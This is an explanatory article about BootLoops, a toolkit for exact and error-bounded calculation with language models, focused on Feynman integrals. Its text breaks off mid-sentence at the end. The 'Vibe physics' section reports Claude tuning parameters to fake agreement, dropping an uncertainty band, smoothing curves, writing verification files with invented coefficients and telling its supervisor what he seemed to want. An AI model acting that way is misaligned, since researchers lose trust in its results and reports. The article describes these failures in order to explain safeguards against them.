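# BootLoops: an open-source toolkit for exact scientific calculation with Claude

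## What BootLoops is and where it came from

BootLoops is an open-source collection of programs that lets a large language model carry out exact or error-bounded calculations in physics, biology, statistics and other quantitative fields. A large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT models, is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to write prose and code in response to requests. In BootLoops, the model plans the calculation and chooses the tools, and conventional programs produce the numbers.

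Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard University, released version 1.0 of BootLoops on 1 October 2026. The code is on GitHub, a public site for sharing software, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. Two texts came out the same day: *BootLoops* (Schwartz, 2026) describes the programs and the kinds of calculation they make possible, and *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026), a guest essay on Anthropic's website, explains how the project came about.

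Claude ran all the computations in the paper, but Schwartz writes that any language model able to issue commands and read their output should be able to operate and extend the toolkit. Goodtech's *Cessez d'apprendre Python*, a French report on the release, lists Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models as suitable. It also states that BootLoops provides an error certificate for every numerical result, whereas the paper reports proven error bounds for only some results. The formulas that BootLoops finds for particle-physics integrals agree with an independent calculation to at least thirty digits, but Schwartz warns that this is not a proof.

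Sina's *哈佛物理教授用Claude三个月横扫18个领域36个难题后，他总结出了一套可复现的AI科研框架* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay, reports that Schwartz and 19 collaborators started from about 400 candidate problems and finished 36 manuscripts in three months, or about one for every eleven candidates. The manuscripts cover 18 fields, including cosmology, ecology, population genetics, economics and linguistics. Anthropic's summary of the essay is less specific, listing ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields.

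Several earlier systems also combine a language model with research software. FunSearch pairs a model with a program that scores its proposals, and has led to new constructions in combinatorics. The AI Scientist takes a machine-learning project from the idea to the written paper. Robin, built by the research organisation FutureHouse, proposed a drug candidate for an eye disease, and laboratory experiments then supported the proposal. Schwartz distinguishes BootLoops from these systems because they aim at autonomous science, whereas his toolkit is for a model working under human supervision. The toolkit's methods come from collider physics, number theory, statistics and numerical analysis, and he does not present them as new. Its contribution is to collect them as working programs in one place.

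### Some basic terms

An agent is a language model run in a loop, issuing commands, reading their output and deciding what to do next. In a project that preceded BootLoops, for instance, Claude compiled an old Fortran program called EVENT2, wrote scripts to analyse its output and began generating simulated particle collisions. A chatbot that can only reply with text might have written the same scripts, but a person would have had to run them and paste back the results.

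A harness is the software through which people operate a language model, such as Claude Code for Claude or Codex for GPT. Harnesses can be nested. For example, a user may run Codex, which supplies the loop, and have the model use BootLoops, which supplies the scientific programs and the instructions for using them.

The difference between exact and floating-point calculation is easiest to see in a case where it matters a great deal. Ordinary computer arithmetic is floating-point: it keeps about sixteen significant digits of each number and rounds off the rest. Schwartz illustrates the danger with Muller's recurrence, a standard example in numerical analysis, in which each number follows from the two before it:

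$$x_n = 111 - \frac{1}{x_{n-1}}\left(1130 - \frac{3000}{x_{n-2}}\right).$$

The sequence starts with $x_0 = 2$ and $x_1 = -4$. Calculated in exact fractions, the next terms are 37/2 and 347/37, and the sequence settles towards 6. The term $x_{100}$ is a ratio of two whole numbers of 79 and 78 digits, and equals about 6.000000016. A computer working with sixteen digits returns 100. This happens because the recurrence has a second solution that tends to 100. The first rounding error introduces a small amount of that solution, which grows about seventeenfold at every step relative to the true one. Working with fifty digits delays the failure, but the output is still 100. The user sees no sign of the error in the printed result. Exact arithmetic avoids the problem by keeping every term as a fraction. Where that is impractical, a program can carry a proven bound on the error through every step.

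A Monte Carlo estimate has a different weakness. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely beforehand. The probability of one particular sequence of eight heads and two tails is then an average over all the possible biases $x$:

$$\int_0^1 x^8 (1-x)^2\,dx = \frac{8!\,2!}{11!} = \frac{1}{495}.$$

The Monte Carlo method draws values of $x$ at random, calculates $x^8(1-x)^2$ for each, and takes the mean. A thousand draws typically give an error of about 4 percent, and each further correct digit requires a hundred times as many draws. Many sciences normally estimate such averages this way because their integrals have many variables.

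The expression with factorials is a closed form, meaning an explicit formula in named functions and constants rather than a table of numerical values. For $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, the formula is $k!\,(n-k)!/(n+1)!$. It covers every possible outcome of the experiment, and anyone can evaluate it to any number of digits. Many integrals have no closed form in familiar functions, and part of the work with BootLoops is finding out which do.

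### The "Vibe physics" experiment

Schwartz first tried a different way of working. *Vibe physics* (Schwartz 2026), an essay Anthropic published on 23 March, describes how he supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a particle physics calculation during the last two weeks of December 2025. Under rules he set himself, he could give Claude only text prompts and could not edit files or paste in his own calculations, but he could pass on what Gemini and GPT had worked out from text prompts alone.

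The calculation concerned collisions between electrons and positrons, which produce a spray of particles. The C-parameter is a single number that describes the shape of the spray, and physicists have measured its distribution very precisely. The standard approximations to the theory of the strong nuclear force break down at a kink in the distribution called the Sudakov shoulder, and the task was to correct the prediction there. Schwartz picked a problem at the level of a second-year graduate student, which he was confident he could solve himself, so that he could check every step. He first asked for the whole paper in a single prompt, and every leading model of the time failed.

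The work went much faster with a plan. Three language models helped draw up a list of 102 tasks in seven stages, and Claude went through them one at a time, writing a summary of each to a file so it could look up earlier results. The first pass took about two and a half hours. By the end of the third day there was a twenty-page draft with equations, references and plots in which the theory agreed well with the simulation.

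Much of that agreement was false. When Schwartz read the draft closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the mistakes that made them differ. For one plot, he had asked for a band showing three kinds of uncertainty. Claude left one out because it judged it too large, then smoothed the curve, so the plot looked just as a physicist would hope.

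Asking for checks did not fix this, because Claude also reported checks it had not made. When asked to confirm that its formulas agreed with a simpler approximation, it wrote "verification" documents containing coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper. It tended to stop looking after finding one error, and under pressure it would give the answer Schwartz seemed to want. Written instructions to show each calculation or admit ignorance helped only a little.

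The most serious mistake was at the start of the derivation, in the factorization formula, which splits a complicated prediction into simpler pieces that physicists can calculate separately. Claude had copied the formula from a different physical system without adapting it, and every later result depended on it. The formula looked so natural that Schwartz missed the error at first, and he took hours to trace the trouble to it. The repair was quicker, with Schwartz telling Claude which piece was wrong and Claude deriving a new one from first principles, then redoing the calculations that followed.

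Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check the detailed working. The models caught one another's errors, and agreement among all three was a good sign, but he still found a few places where all three had missed the same terms. Models that have learned from much the same literature can make the same mistakes, so a result from one language model can still be wrong after another has approved it.

The paper appeared on 5 January 2026 after more than 110 drafts and includes a new factorization theorem. Schwartz estimates that the project would have taken him three to five months without AI, or one to two years with a student, and concludes that Claude sped up his research tenfold. This is one person's estimate from one project, which he chose because he could have done it alone. A less expert user might have got the three-day draft just as quickly but accepted it as correct.

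### Problems that suit the model

By October, Schwartz had stopped trying to make Claude behave like a student. Sina reports his complaint that the earlier collaboration, though fast, had been an ordeal because he had to correct the prose sentence by sentence and keep pulling the model back from side issues and dead ends. Schwartz blames an "impedance mismatch", a physics term for two systems that each work well but pass little energy between them when joined. Sound, for example, travels well through both air and water, but a shout above a lake hardly reaches a diver because the surface reflects nearly all of it. Schwartz argues that much of the effort scientists put into language models is similarly lost because the models, though good at science, are not scientists, and what they do well is a poor match for what scientists want.

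Schwartz's remedy was to choose problems that suit what current language models can do, which his essay calls "Claude-shaped" problems. Typically, one field is stuck on a question that another field already has the method to answer, and few people know both fields. A model trained on the literature of both can find the connection and write the code to apply the method, which often takes a person weeks.

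In air-pollution regulation, for example, whether a town meets a legal limit may depend on the last digit of a figure calculated in several prescribed steps. Numerical analysts have had ways of bounding rounding errors since the 1960s, but someone who works with air-quality data may never have met them. Schwartz calls the unexplored territory the convex hull of scientific knowledge. In geometry, a convex hull is the region obtained by filling in everything between a given set of points. Here the points are what the separate fields already know, and the space between them contains every pairing of a method from one field with a question from another. Schwartz says the approach does not try to push furthest in any one direction, so it is poorly suited to problems that need a new idea.

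The other requirement is that the answer should be easy to check, which the errors in "Vibe physics" had not been. An expert had needed several hours of reading to find the wrong formula in December. Feynman integrals, Schwartz's own specialty, are easier to check. They are many-dimensional integrals that contribute to the predicted probability of a particle process. Solving the hardest of them can be enough work for a doctoral thesis, but once someone proposes a closed form, Sina explains, anyone can run two short programs, one for the formula and one for the original integral, and compare the results digit by digit. Adjusting a parameter may make a curve match a plot, where the eye sees two or three digits at best, but it will not make thirty digits match at a point that wasn't used to find the formula.

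The integrals also suited a language model because the methods for them were scattered. Over the past twenty years, physicists had developed a "bootstrap", which imposes known constraints on the answer until only one possibility remains. They had then combined it with very precise numerical values for cases where the constraints leave more than one possibility. Using it takes physics, pure mathematics and a lot of programming, and hardly anyone is expert in all three.

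The toolkit began in the summer of 2026, after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Schwartz wanted to see whether the model's skill in computer security would carry over to scientific computing. According to Sina, the first assignment was to bring methods written in four programming languages into a single framework, and to write programs for those that existed only as descriptions in papers. In about twenty minutes, Claude reproduced the result of one of Schwartz's earlier papers, for which he had spent several weeks writing code. It also identified an inefficient step in his method and supplied a better algorithm that he had not known. The comparison somewhat favors the model, since it had a published result to aim at, but it still saves time for anyone who has to rebuild an old calculation before extending it.

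Schwartz then turned to integrals that nobody had computed. Claude kept to the simplest class of functions, those related to the logarithm, until he pushed it towards the harder elliptic ones, so he was still setting the direction even on well-chosen problems. Within a few weeks they had thirty integrals in closed form, fifteen of them new.

A resemblance between formulas took the project beyond physics. The integrand in the coin example above is a product of $x$ and $1-x$, each raised to the number of times an outcome occurred. A large class of Feynman integrals has the same form, with more variables and more complicated polynomials. Schwartz knew that his integrals turned up in cosmology and string theory. According to Sina, Claude pointed out that they also match the integrals statisticians use to compare models of count data. Those occur throughout population genetics, ecology and the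 study of evolutionary trees, where researchers mostly estimate them by Monte Carlo. Claude's claims of major results were often nonsense, which Schwartz could usually recognize in physics but not in these other fields, so he began to look for specialists who could.

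## Dividing the work between the model, the programs and the person

In a BootLoops calculation, a person decides what to compute and what standard the answer must meet, the model plans the work, and the programs do the arithmetic. Schwartz sees this as a third stage in the history of scientific computing. At first, people wrote programs and knew exactly what each one did. With machine learning, they designed neural networks instead, let a computer fit them to data, and interpreted the results. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's structure from its sequence, works this way. Now an agent can write, run and revise a program and interpret the answer. The result is an ordinary program, as in the first stage, that anyone can read and rerun.

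### Starting a project

To use BootLoops, a person needs the code from GitHub and a harness that lets a model run commands. Goodtech names Claude Code, Cursor and Codex as suitable. The required steps can be done without a licence for Mathematica, the commercial system for which physicists wrote several of the original packages.

The model should begin by reading the toolkit's instruction files, which describe what each tool does, when to use it, what its output means and how to test its answer. Each program also has its own page in an online registry. More than 60,000 open-source projects use a similar kind of file, AGENTS.md, to give coding agents a project's build steps, tests and conventions. A model using BootLoops needs scientific guidance as well, because a program can run without errors and still be the wrong one for the problem.

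The toolkit also includes working protocols. One is to test a method on planted answers before using it on real data. A model about to search a long text for a hidden pattern, for example, would first plant a pattern of the same kind and see whether the search found it. Another is to record the source and precision of every reference value, since a number copied from an old paper to eight digits cannot confirm a new result to thirty.

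If the toolkit already has what the project needs, the model can start computing. Otherwise it should look for an existing tool that nearly fits and extend it, and write a new one only if that fails.

### A calculation from start to finish

To get a formula for a Feynman integral that nobody has computed, a physicist specifies the diagram, which shows how the particles interact, and the standard the formula must meet. For his own integrals, Schwartz requires an explicit formula that agrees with an independent calculation to at least thirty digits and that a Python script can evaluate to any precision on an ordinary laptop. Sina reports that, according to the project's website, this standard is meant to stop an AI from cheating.

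The model first classifies the shape associated with the integral, which is defined by the points where certain polynomials in the integrand equal zero. If the shape is a sphere, the answer contains logarithms and related functions. If it is an elliptic curve or a more complicated shape (a K3 surface or Calabi–Yau manifold), the answer needs less familiar functions.

The model then proposes a set of functions to search for the answer. It runs programs that calculate the integral at chosen points and others that find which combination of the functions fits. After each step it reads the output and decides what to run next. When no formula passes the test, Schwartz reports what the run established, which may be a numerical value with a proven error bound or a proof that no formula of the proposed kind exists.

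When the toolkit lacks an operation that a problem needs, the model writes the missing routine and tests it on problems with known answers. If the results match, the routine becomes part of the toolkit.

Every digit has to come from a program, not from the model. In "Vibe physics", by contrast, Claude invented coefficients.

### The nine classes of program

Schwartz sorts the main programs into nine classes. The programs share data formats, so one program's output can be the next one's input. The table gives one example from each class.

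| Class | Example | What the example computes | Where the output goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction engines | Kira | Relations that express a family of integrals through its master integrals | Differential equations and evaluators |
| Singularities and geometry | SOFIA | The points where an integral can be singular | The list of functions allowed in the formula |
| Differential equations and transport | Annihilator | The differential or recurrence equation that a function satisfies | Calculations at new points, and proofs about possible formulas |
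| Evaluators | AMFlow.cpp | Values of master integrals to hundreds of digits | The search for exact constants |
| Closure and naming | PSLQ | The exact combination of given constants that equals a value | The candidate formula |
| Ball arithmetic | Baller | Numbers with proven error bounds | Statistical calculations and audits |
| Evidence and statistics | Mixalot | The exact evidence of a model that mixes several populations | The comparison of hypotheses |
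| Enumeration and audits | Terrier | Complete lists of the cases that a string theory allows | Questions about all the cases at once |
| Integrity | Seedling's preflight check | Whether a family of integrals matches its diagram | Permission to start the reduction |

The coin example from the previous section shows what a reduction engine does. Consider the family of integrals

$$I(a,b) = \int_0^1 x^a (1-x)^b\,dx$$

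for whole numbers $a$ and $b$. Integration by parts connects each member of the family to its neighbours:

$$I(a+1,b) = \frac{a+1}{a+b+2}\,I(a,b), \qquad I(a,b+1) = \frac{b+1}{a+b+2}\,I(a,b).$$

Every member is therefore a known fraction times $I(0,0)$, the family's only master integral, which equals 1. Ten multiplications starting from $I(0,0)$ then give, without any integration, $I(8,2) = 1/495$, the probability for eight heads and two tails.

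Families of Feynman integrals work the same way on a much larger scale. The members have the same factors raised to different whole-number powers, and one calculation may need thousands or millions of them. The list of master integrals is finite but can be long. One diagram that Schwartz and Claude solved, with two loops and five external particles, has 98 master integrals. A large reduction can exhaust a computer's memory, so the toolkit includes a program that predicts beforehand how much memory a reduction will need.

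The search for a formula then follows two paths. In the first, the reduction engine passes the master integrals to programs that work out how each one changes with the particles' masses and energies, and an evaluator computes the integrals to very high precision. In the second, SOFIA starts from the diagram alone and finds where the integral can be singular, meaning where it may become infinite or stop varying smoothly. Those points limit which functions the answer can contain. The "closure and naming" programs then look for the exact coefficients that make a combination of the allowed functions match the computed values.

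The remaining classes mostly serve other kinds of calculation, although the divisions are not strict. Annihilator, for instance, began as a tool for Feynman integrals and now also finds the recurrences that connect statistical integrals. The integrity programs check the output of all the other classes.

### Choosing among the four kinds of calculation

Schwartz uses these programs for four kinds of calculation. The right kind for a new problem depends mainly on the form of answer the user wants.

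For a formula that gives an integral's value for any input, the place to start is the method for Feynman integrals. It applies when the integrand is a product of polynomials raised to powers, as it often is in collider physics, cosmology and gravitational-wave theory. Researchers in these fields usually calculate the integral numerically, one point at a time.

Bayesian evidence is the right calculation when the user has counts and wants to know which of several explanations they support. These might be counts of DNA patterns that could fit more than one evolutionary tree, or of common words in a text that may have more than one author. The exact method applies only if the probability of every outcome under each explanation is a polynomial in that explanation's unknown parameters.

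Enumeration and proof are the right methods for questions about "all" or "none". A string theorist may ask whether any of the allowed arrangements of a theory has a certain property, and checking a sample can't rule it out. The designers of a clinical trial may want the exact chance that their rules approve a useless drug, which means summing over every possible sequence of patient outcomes instead of simulating a few thousand trials.

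The fourth kind of calculation is for numbers that already have a known method but whose digits are in doubt. It includes checking published figures, such as those used to decide whether a town meets the US ozone limit.

A single problem can need more than one kind of work. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, gives star ratings to health plans by sorting their scores into bins. Finding the best bins is an exhaustive search, and checking the published bins against them is an audit. The kind of work can also change along the way. Schwartz's search for a general formula for the Watson integral, which describes a random walk on a cubic lattice, ended in a proof that no formula of the type he wanted exists.

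None of the four helps much when the main uncertainty is in the data, because exact arithmetic can't correct badly measured scores.

*BootLoops* reports results only for the Feynman integrals and the Watson integral. For the other applications, it explains the calculation, and the companion manuscripts report the findings.

### How the toolkit grows

Many of the methods already existed as public programs, but in four languages: Wolfram Language (used in Mathematica), C++, Python and Julia. The Mathematica packages were the most awkward because they rely on Mathematica's built-in routines for tasks such as linear algebra and high-precision arithmetic.

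SOFIA was one of these packages. To port it, Schwartz and Claude first wrote their own libraries for the general tasks, in C++ and Julia, from standard published algorithms. Schwartz says nobody tried to reverse-engineer Mathematica's routines. Schwartz and Claude then translated SOFIA's own code to call the new libraries. The physics is still that of SOFIA's creators, but the whole program is now open to inspection, and a language model can read and change all of it. The reduction program Blade was ported the same way. Sina credits the theory and original code behind Blade and AMFlow, two of the toolkit's central programs, to Ma Yanqing's group at Peking University.

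Other programmers had already rewritten AMFlow in C++ as AMFlow.cpp, so Claude did not need to port it. But partway through a problem, the program could no longer distinguish families of solutions that nearly coincide at very high precision. Claude rebuilt the part that solves the equations and kept the result as a fork, a full copy of the original project with the changes added. The original code, licence and credits remain intact, and AMFlow.cpp's maintainers can adopt the improvements.

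Other methods existed only in papers. The Eichler program, for example, uses a mathematical theory from the 1950s to evaluate the Eichler integrals that appear in elliptic Feynman integrals. Claude's quick reproduction of Schwartz's earlier paper suggests that implementing a well-described method now takes little work, so the lack of published code is a much smaller obstacle than it used to be.

For a few steps, Schwartz could find no public program. Programs such as SOFIA find where an integral is singular, but the next step requires a list of the basic expressions from which the answer can be built, which physicists call its alphabet. Claude wrote Landau Alphabet to produce that list, and a companion program, Ansatzer, to assemble the candidate formula and count the coefficients still to be found. ERAS, a routine that keeps error bounds narrow, came about in a similar way during a statistical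 project.

Schwartz estimates that the Feynman integrals alone required about a hundred new programs. Sina counts a little over fifty tools on the project's website, so many of the hundred are presumably small programs inside larger tools.

A tool written for one problem has usually proved useful for others. Eichler originally evaluated a single function. Claude extended it to a family of elliptic curves, and later to K3 surfaces and Calabi–Yau manifolds. Annihilator began in particle physics and has since been used on more distant problems, first evolutionary trees and then the Watson integral. The drawback is that a bug in a shared routine can affect results in several fields at once.

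### Changing the model

Using BootLoops does not change the language model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training on which its behaviour depends. Solving a difficult integral therefore does not make the model better at integrals. Any improvement is in the programs and their documentation, which the next user can download.

Two experiments from other fields support the idea that better tools can make up for a weaker model. In Hugging Face's *Don't Train the Model, Evolve the Harness* (2026), an automated process repeatedly rewrote the code around an open model without changing the model's weights. On legal tasks not used in that process, the model went from meeting 63.4 percent of individual requirements to meeting 80.1 percent, but the share of tasks it fully completed rose only from zero to 5 percent. *Vibes, meet rigor* (2026), a SciPy conference talk, describes a test on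 code for Starsim, a framework for modelling the spread of disease. Claude Opus did better than the other models, but giving a model access to specialised tools improved the results more than choosing the best model did.

BootLoops users can change models fairly easily, because a new model can read the same instruction files and run the same programs. Earlier results don't depend on the model either, since the programs return the same output for the same input whichever model runs them. A different model may still choose a worse method or misread the output. Claude ran all of Schwartz's calculations, so how well other models would plan them is unknown. A user who switches could first test the new model on a problem that Claude has already solved.

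### What still depends on the model's judgment

Schwartz writes that "no result rests on the model's judgment". This is true of the arithmetic, but the model also chooses methods, sets up problems and writes code. Only some kinds of mistakes in these steps would be detected.

In the search for a formula, a bad choice of method usually wastes time but does no other harm. If Claude proposes the wrong set of functions, no combination of them will match the integral to thirty digits, so the search fails. A failed search could mislead someone into thinking no formula exists, but the programs report only that they found none with coefficients below a stated size. Ruling out formulas altogether requires a separate proof.

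Setting up the wrong problem is more dangerous, because the programs will then solve the wrong problem correctly. For Feynman integrals, the preflight check in the table above guards against this by comparing the integrals with the diagram. In statistics, some choices have no equivalent check. Suppose again that a coin lands heads eight times in ten. If "biased" means that every probability of heads is equally likely, the result is about 2.1 times as probable with a biased coin as with a fair one. If it means that the probability of heads is exactly 80 percent, the ratio is about 6.9. By a common convention, a ratio below about three is hardly worth mentioning, so the conclusion depends on which definition the model used. The programs can calculate both ratios exactly, but this doesn't show which definition suits the coin.

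Errors in code are harder to classify. Apart from the forks of public packages, Claude wrote all of BootLoops, including many of the programs that check other programs. A search that should examine every case may skip some because of a bug and still report that it has finished. Schwartz recommends planting artificial cases and checking that the program finds them. This catches many bugs, but a model that has misunderstood the problem may build the same mistake into both the search and the planted cases, much as the three models in "Vibe physics" shared some oversights.

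The claim holds best where someone can check the final result without the model. The proof about the Watson integral rests on an identity that anyone can confirm by differentiation, so its validity doesn't depend on how Claude found the identity or how many mistakes it made first.

The person's knowledge matters for the same reason. Schwartz says the toolkit makes specialised methods easy to use "even for someone who does not fully understand how they work", but in an earlier essay he called expertise in the field essential for judging Claude's accuracy. Both statements can be true if they refer to different parts of the job. Someone who has never studied Feynman integrals can compare two numbers digit by digit, but only someone who knows the subject can decide whether the integral was the right one to compute, or whether a statistical model describes real trees or patients.

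### Other tools for scientists

The tool most similar to BootLoops is probably Claude Science, a desktop application that Anthropic released on 30 June 2026. It runs analyses on the user's own computer, and Anthropic says the application can trace every step from the raw data to the finished figure. *Test Driving Claude Science* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, describes a trial on the day of release. The application worked alone for a couple of hours on a literature review and a data project that the reviewer had put off for more than a year. It didn't get everything right at the first attempt, but the reviewer considered it a big improvement on earlier ways of working. Mackenzie reported in *Early Verdicts on Claude Science* that scientists liked many of the features but thought the application's reasoning needed work.

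Schwartz compares BootLoops to Claude Science because both are meant to make agents easier for scientists to use. Unlike Claude Science, BootLoops is open source and works with models from any company. Claude Science keeps a record of every step, which shows where a number came from and helps when a model has dropped some data or invented a value. The record doesn't show whether the number is accurate. For example, a computer working through Muller's recurrence with sixteen digits can record every step perfectly and still return the wrong answer. A scientist can run BootLoops inside Claude Science to have its error bounds as well as the record.

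Schwartz has also worked on a system with a much narrower purpose. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) describes an open-source procedure that starts from the data and code economists publish with their articles. A language model first tries to reproduce the original calculations and tests how sensitive they are to changes in the analysis. It then looks for a faster or more accurate method, and finally for a useful extension. The procedure flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of 4,452 articles or their appendices. In 496 articles, it found a way to make a calculation more than ten times faster without losing accuracy.

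A fixed procedure suits that task because every article has published numbers to compare against, and the same steps make sense for all of them. BootLoops has to handle problems as different as an integral from particle physics and a disputed text, so it leaves the choice of steps to the model. The user therefore has more to check at the beginning of a project, when the model classifies the problem.

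In FunSearch and The AI Scientist, both from 2024, the person had less to do once the work had started. With FunSearch, people had to define success in advance, precisely enough for a program to measure it.

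## Computing a Feynman integral in closed form

Schwartz and Claude built the first BootLoops tools for Feynman integrals, which come from quantum field theory, the theory of elementary particles and the forces between them. To predict how often colliding particles produce a Higgs boson, for example, physicists calculate a scattering amplitude, a complex number whose squared magnitude gives the probability. Amplitudes also enter predictions about gravitational waves and the large-scale structure of the universe, as McLeod (2026) explained in *The Landau Bootstrap*, a seminar at the SLAC laboratory.

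### What a Feynman integral is

Physicists build an amplitude from Feynman diagrams, in which lines represent particles and the points where lines meet represent interactions. If a diagram has no closed loop, the momenta of the incoming and outgoing particles determine the momentum along every line. Each closed loop leaves one momentum undetermined, and physicists must integrate over all its possible values. Diagrams with more loops usually give smaller corrections, so they matter most for precise predictions.

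A diagram with $L$ loops and $N$ internal lines gives

$$I(a_1,\dots,a_N)=\int\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{d^dk_\ell}{i\pi^{d/2}}\;\frac{1}{D_1^{a_1}\cdots D_N^{a_N}},\qquad D_j=q_j^2-m_j^2.$$

Here $k_\ell$ is the undetermined momentum of loop $\ell$, while $q_j$ and $m_j$ are the momentum and mass of the particle on line $j$. The powers $a_j$ are whole numbers, and changing them gives the other members of the same family. Many of these integrals are infinite in exactly four space-time dimensions, so physicists set the number of dimensions to $d=4-2\varepsilon$ and expand the result in powers of $\varepsilon$. The infinities then appear as powers of $1/\varepsilon$, and the coefficient of each power is a separate function to calculate.

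A standard change of variables, Feynman parametrisation, replaces the momenta with ordinary variables $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and brings every such integral to the form

$$I(s;\varepsilon)=\int_\Delta d^nx\,\prod_i P_i(x;s)^{\nu_i+\mu_i\varepsilon}.$$

Here $s$ stands for all the masses and external momenta, $\Delta$ is the region of integration, and the $P_i$ are polynomials with fixed exponents. A Feynman diagram has two such polynomials, and a program can generate both from the diagram. One has a term for each way of cutting lines until no loop is left. The other also contains the masses and momenta.

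The smallest useful example is the "bubble", in which two lines connect the same two points. If both particles have mass 1, and space-time has two dimensions so that the result is finite, the integral is

$$B(s)=\int_0^1\frac{dx}{1-s\,x(1-x)},$$

where $s$ is the square of the energy entering the diagram. This is a single polynomial raised to the power $-1$. Physicists often start in two dimensions because known relations connect the results to those in four.

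### Hard to solve, easy to evaluate

Anyone who has taken a calculus course can integrate the bubble. Adding a third line between the same two points produces the "sunrise", a two-loop diagram whose integral in two dimensions is

$$S(s)=\int_0^\infty\!\!\int_0^\infty\frac{dx\,dy}{(1+x+y)(x+y+xy)-s\,xy}.$$

The integral over $y$ gives a logarithm divided by the square root of a fourth-degree polynomial in $x$. No substitution removes that root, so the integral over $x$ can't be written in terms of logarithms and related functions. Diagrams with more lines have more variables to integrate, and each integration can produce functions that make the next one harder.

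To get a number is much easier. The main method is auxiliary-mass flow, which the program AMFlow carries out, and the bubble shows how it works. Replace the 1 in the denominator with a variable $M$, the square of the particles' mass. When $M$ is enormous, the other term hardly matters, and the integral is almost exactly $1/M$. Differentiating with respect to $M$ squares the denominator, which gives another member of the same family. Integration by parts then reduces this to the family's master integrals, the finite set from which all the others follow:

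$$\frac{dB}{dM}=-\frac{2}{4M-s}\left(B+\frac1M\right).$$

The term $1/M$ comes from a simpler diagram with only one line. A program can therefore start at a very large $M$, where the value is known, and solve the equation in short steps down to $M=1$. Each step uses a power series, so more digits require only more terms. AMFlow does this for all the master integrals of a diagram together, and takes the mass through complex values.

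The method works for most integrals of this type, but the auxiliary mass adds a variable to the reduction, which sometimes makes it too demanding for a large diagram. BootLoops also includes two older programs, pySecDec and FIESTA, which evaluate integrals by cutting the region of integration into simpler pieces. They are slower for complicated diagrams, but they share no code with the rest of the toolkit, so a mistake in the other programs is unlikely to recur in them.

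A closed form can give a Feynman integral's value at any energy within its range, while a numerical result, however many digits it has, covers only one set of masses and energies. The closed form also shows which functions the integral consists of and where it has singularities.

### The two methods behind the bootstrap

In the 1950s and 1960s, some physicists tried to determine scattering amplitudes from general principles alone, without specifying an underlying theory in detail. Geoffrey Chew called this approach the bootstrap. A later version applies the idea to a single integral. Stefan Weinzierl's textbook *Feynman Integrals* (2022) describes it for integrals that evaluate to polylogarithms, a family of functions that extends the logarithm. The physicist guesses which arguments the functions should have, writes a sum of all the candidate functions with unknown coefficients, and determines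 the coefficients from known properties of the integral. The book calls the method powerful but heuristic, because it depends on the first guess.

The Landau bootstrap replaces much of that guess with a calculation. In *The Landau Bootstrap* (2024), Hannesdottir, McLeod, Schwartz and a colleague proposed reconstructing a Feynman integral from its singular behaviour alone. The method is named after Lev Landau, who worked out in 1959 where such integrals can be singular. *Bootstrapping elliptic Feynman integrals using Schubert analysis* (2022) had already begun to extend bootstrap methods beyond polylogarithms.

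BootLoops takes its other main method from *Analytic Regression of Feynman Integrals from High-Precision Numerical Sampling* (Barrera, Dersy and colleagues, 2025). Ordinary regression fits a formula to noisy data and returns approximate coefficients such as 0.4998. A program can compute a Feynman integral to as many digits as it needs, so the data have no noise. The coefficients are also exact fractions, so Barrera and colleagues used methods from number theory to recover them exactly. A summary by IAIFI, an American institute for AI and fundamental physics to which several of the group belong, describes this as a route to integrals that had resisted closed-form calculation.

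Schwartz had combined the two methods before BootLoops existed. He presented the combination in December 2025 at the Max Planck Institute for Physics, in a talk titled *Analytical Regression and the Semi-Numerical Landau Bootstrap*. In BootLoops, the combined method has five stages.

### From singularities to a short list of functions

The first stage finds every value of $s$ at which the integral can be singular. For the bubble, the denominator is zero at two values of $x$,

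$$x=\tfrac12\left(1\pm\beta\right),\qquad \beta=\sqrt{1-\tfrac4s}.$$

While $s$ is between 0 and 4, these are complex numbers, one above and one below the path of integration from 0 to 1. As $s$ approaches 4, they converge on the midpoint of the path from opposite sides. The path can then no longer be deformed to avoid them, and the integral diverges. The physical reason is that an energy of 2, whose square is 4, is just enough to create two real particles of mass 1. There is also a possible singularity at $s=0$, where the two values go to infinity.

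For larger diagrams, the public programs SOFIA and PLD find the singular points by algebra, and a third program, Leviathan, recalculates them independently. Landau Alphabet turns these points into the alphabet, a set of expressions called letters that may appear inside the answer's logarithms. For the bubble, the letters are $s$, $4-s$ and $(\beta+1)/(\beta-1)$. A one-loop diagram with five external particles and no masses needs 15 letters.

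The second stage identifies the geometry, and with it the type of function. The programs calculate the maximal cut, which is the residue of the integral where all the propagators $1/D_j$ become infinite together. A residue is the part of a function that survives when one integrates around such an infinite point. For the bubble it is $1/\sqrt{s(s-4)}$, apart from a constant factor. For the sunrise, one variable is left over, and the maximal cut is an integral of the form

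$$\int\frac{dx}{\sqrt{Q(x)}},$$

where $Q$ is the fourth-degree polynomial that made the direct integration difficult.

The equation $y^2=Q(x)$ describes a surface when $x$ and $y$ are complex numbers. If $Q$ has degree two, the surface is a sphere, and a substitution removes the square root. If $Q$ has degree three or four and no repeated zeros, the surface is a torus, like the surface of a ring. Mathematicians call this an elliptic curve because integrals like the one above first came up in calculating the circumference of an ellipse.

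Adding more lines between the same two points gives diagrams that physicists call bananas, which correspond to more complicated shapes. The three-loop banana, with four lines, corresponds to a K3 surface, a higher-dimensional relative of the elliptic curve. The four-loop banana corresponds to a Calabi–Yau threefold, which has one more complex dimension. BootLoops distinguishes these cases by the differential equation that the maximal cut satisfies. When all the masses are equal, the order of this equation equals the number of loops, from one for the bubble to four for the four-loop banana.

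Maggio, Duhr and colleagues (2026), in *Canonical differential equations beyond polylogs*, note that the more difficult geometries occur both in collider predictions and in calculations of gravitational waves. *Recent developments from Feynman integrals* (2024) describes another class beyond the sphere, curves of higher genus, which are surfaces with more than one hole. None of the thirty integrals completed with BootLoops falls in that class.

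On a sphere, the candidate functions are multiple polylogarithms. Each is a chain of integrals, one inside another, as in the dilogarithm

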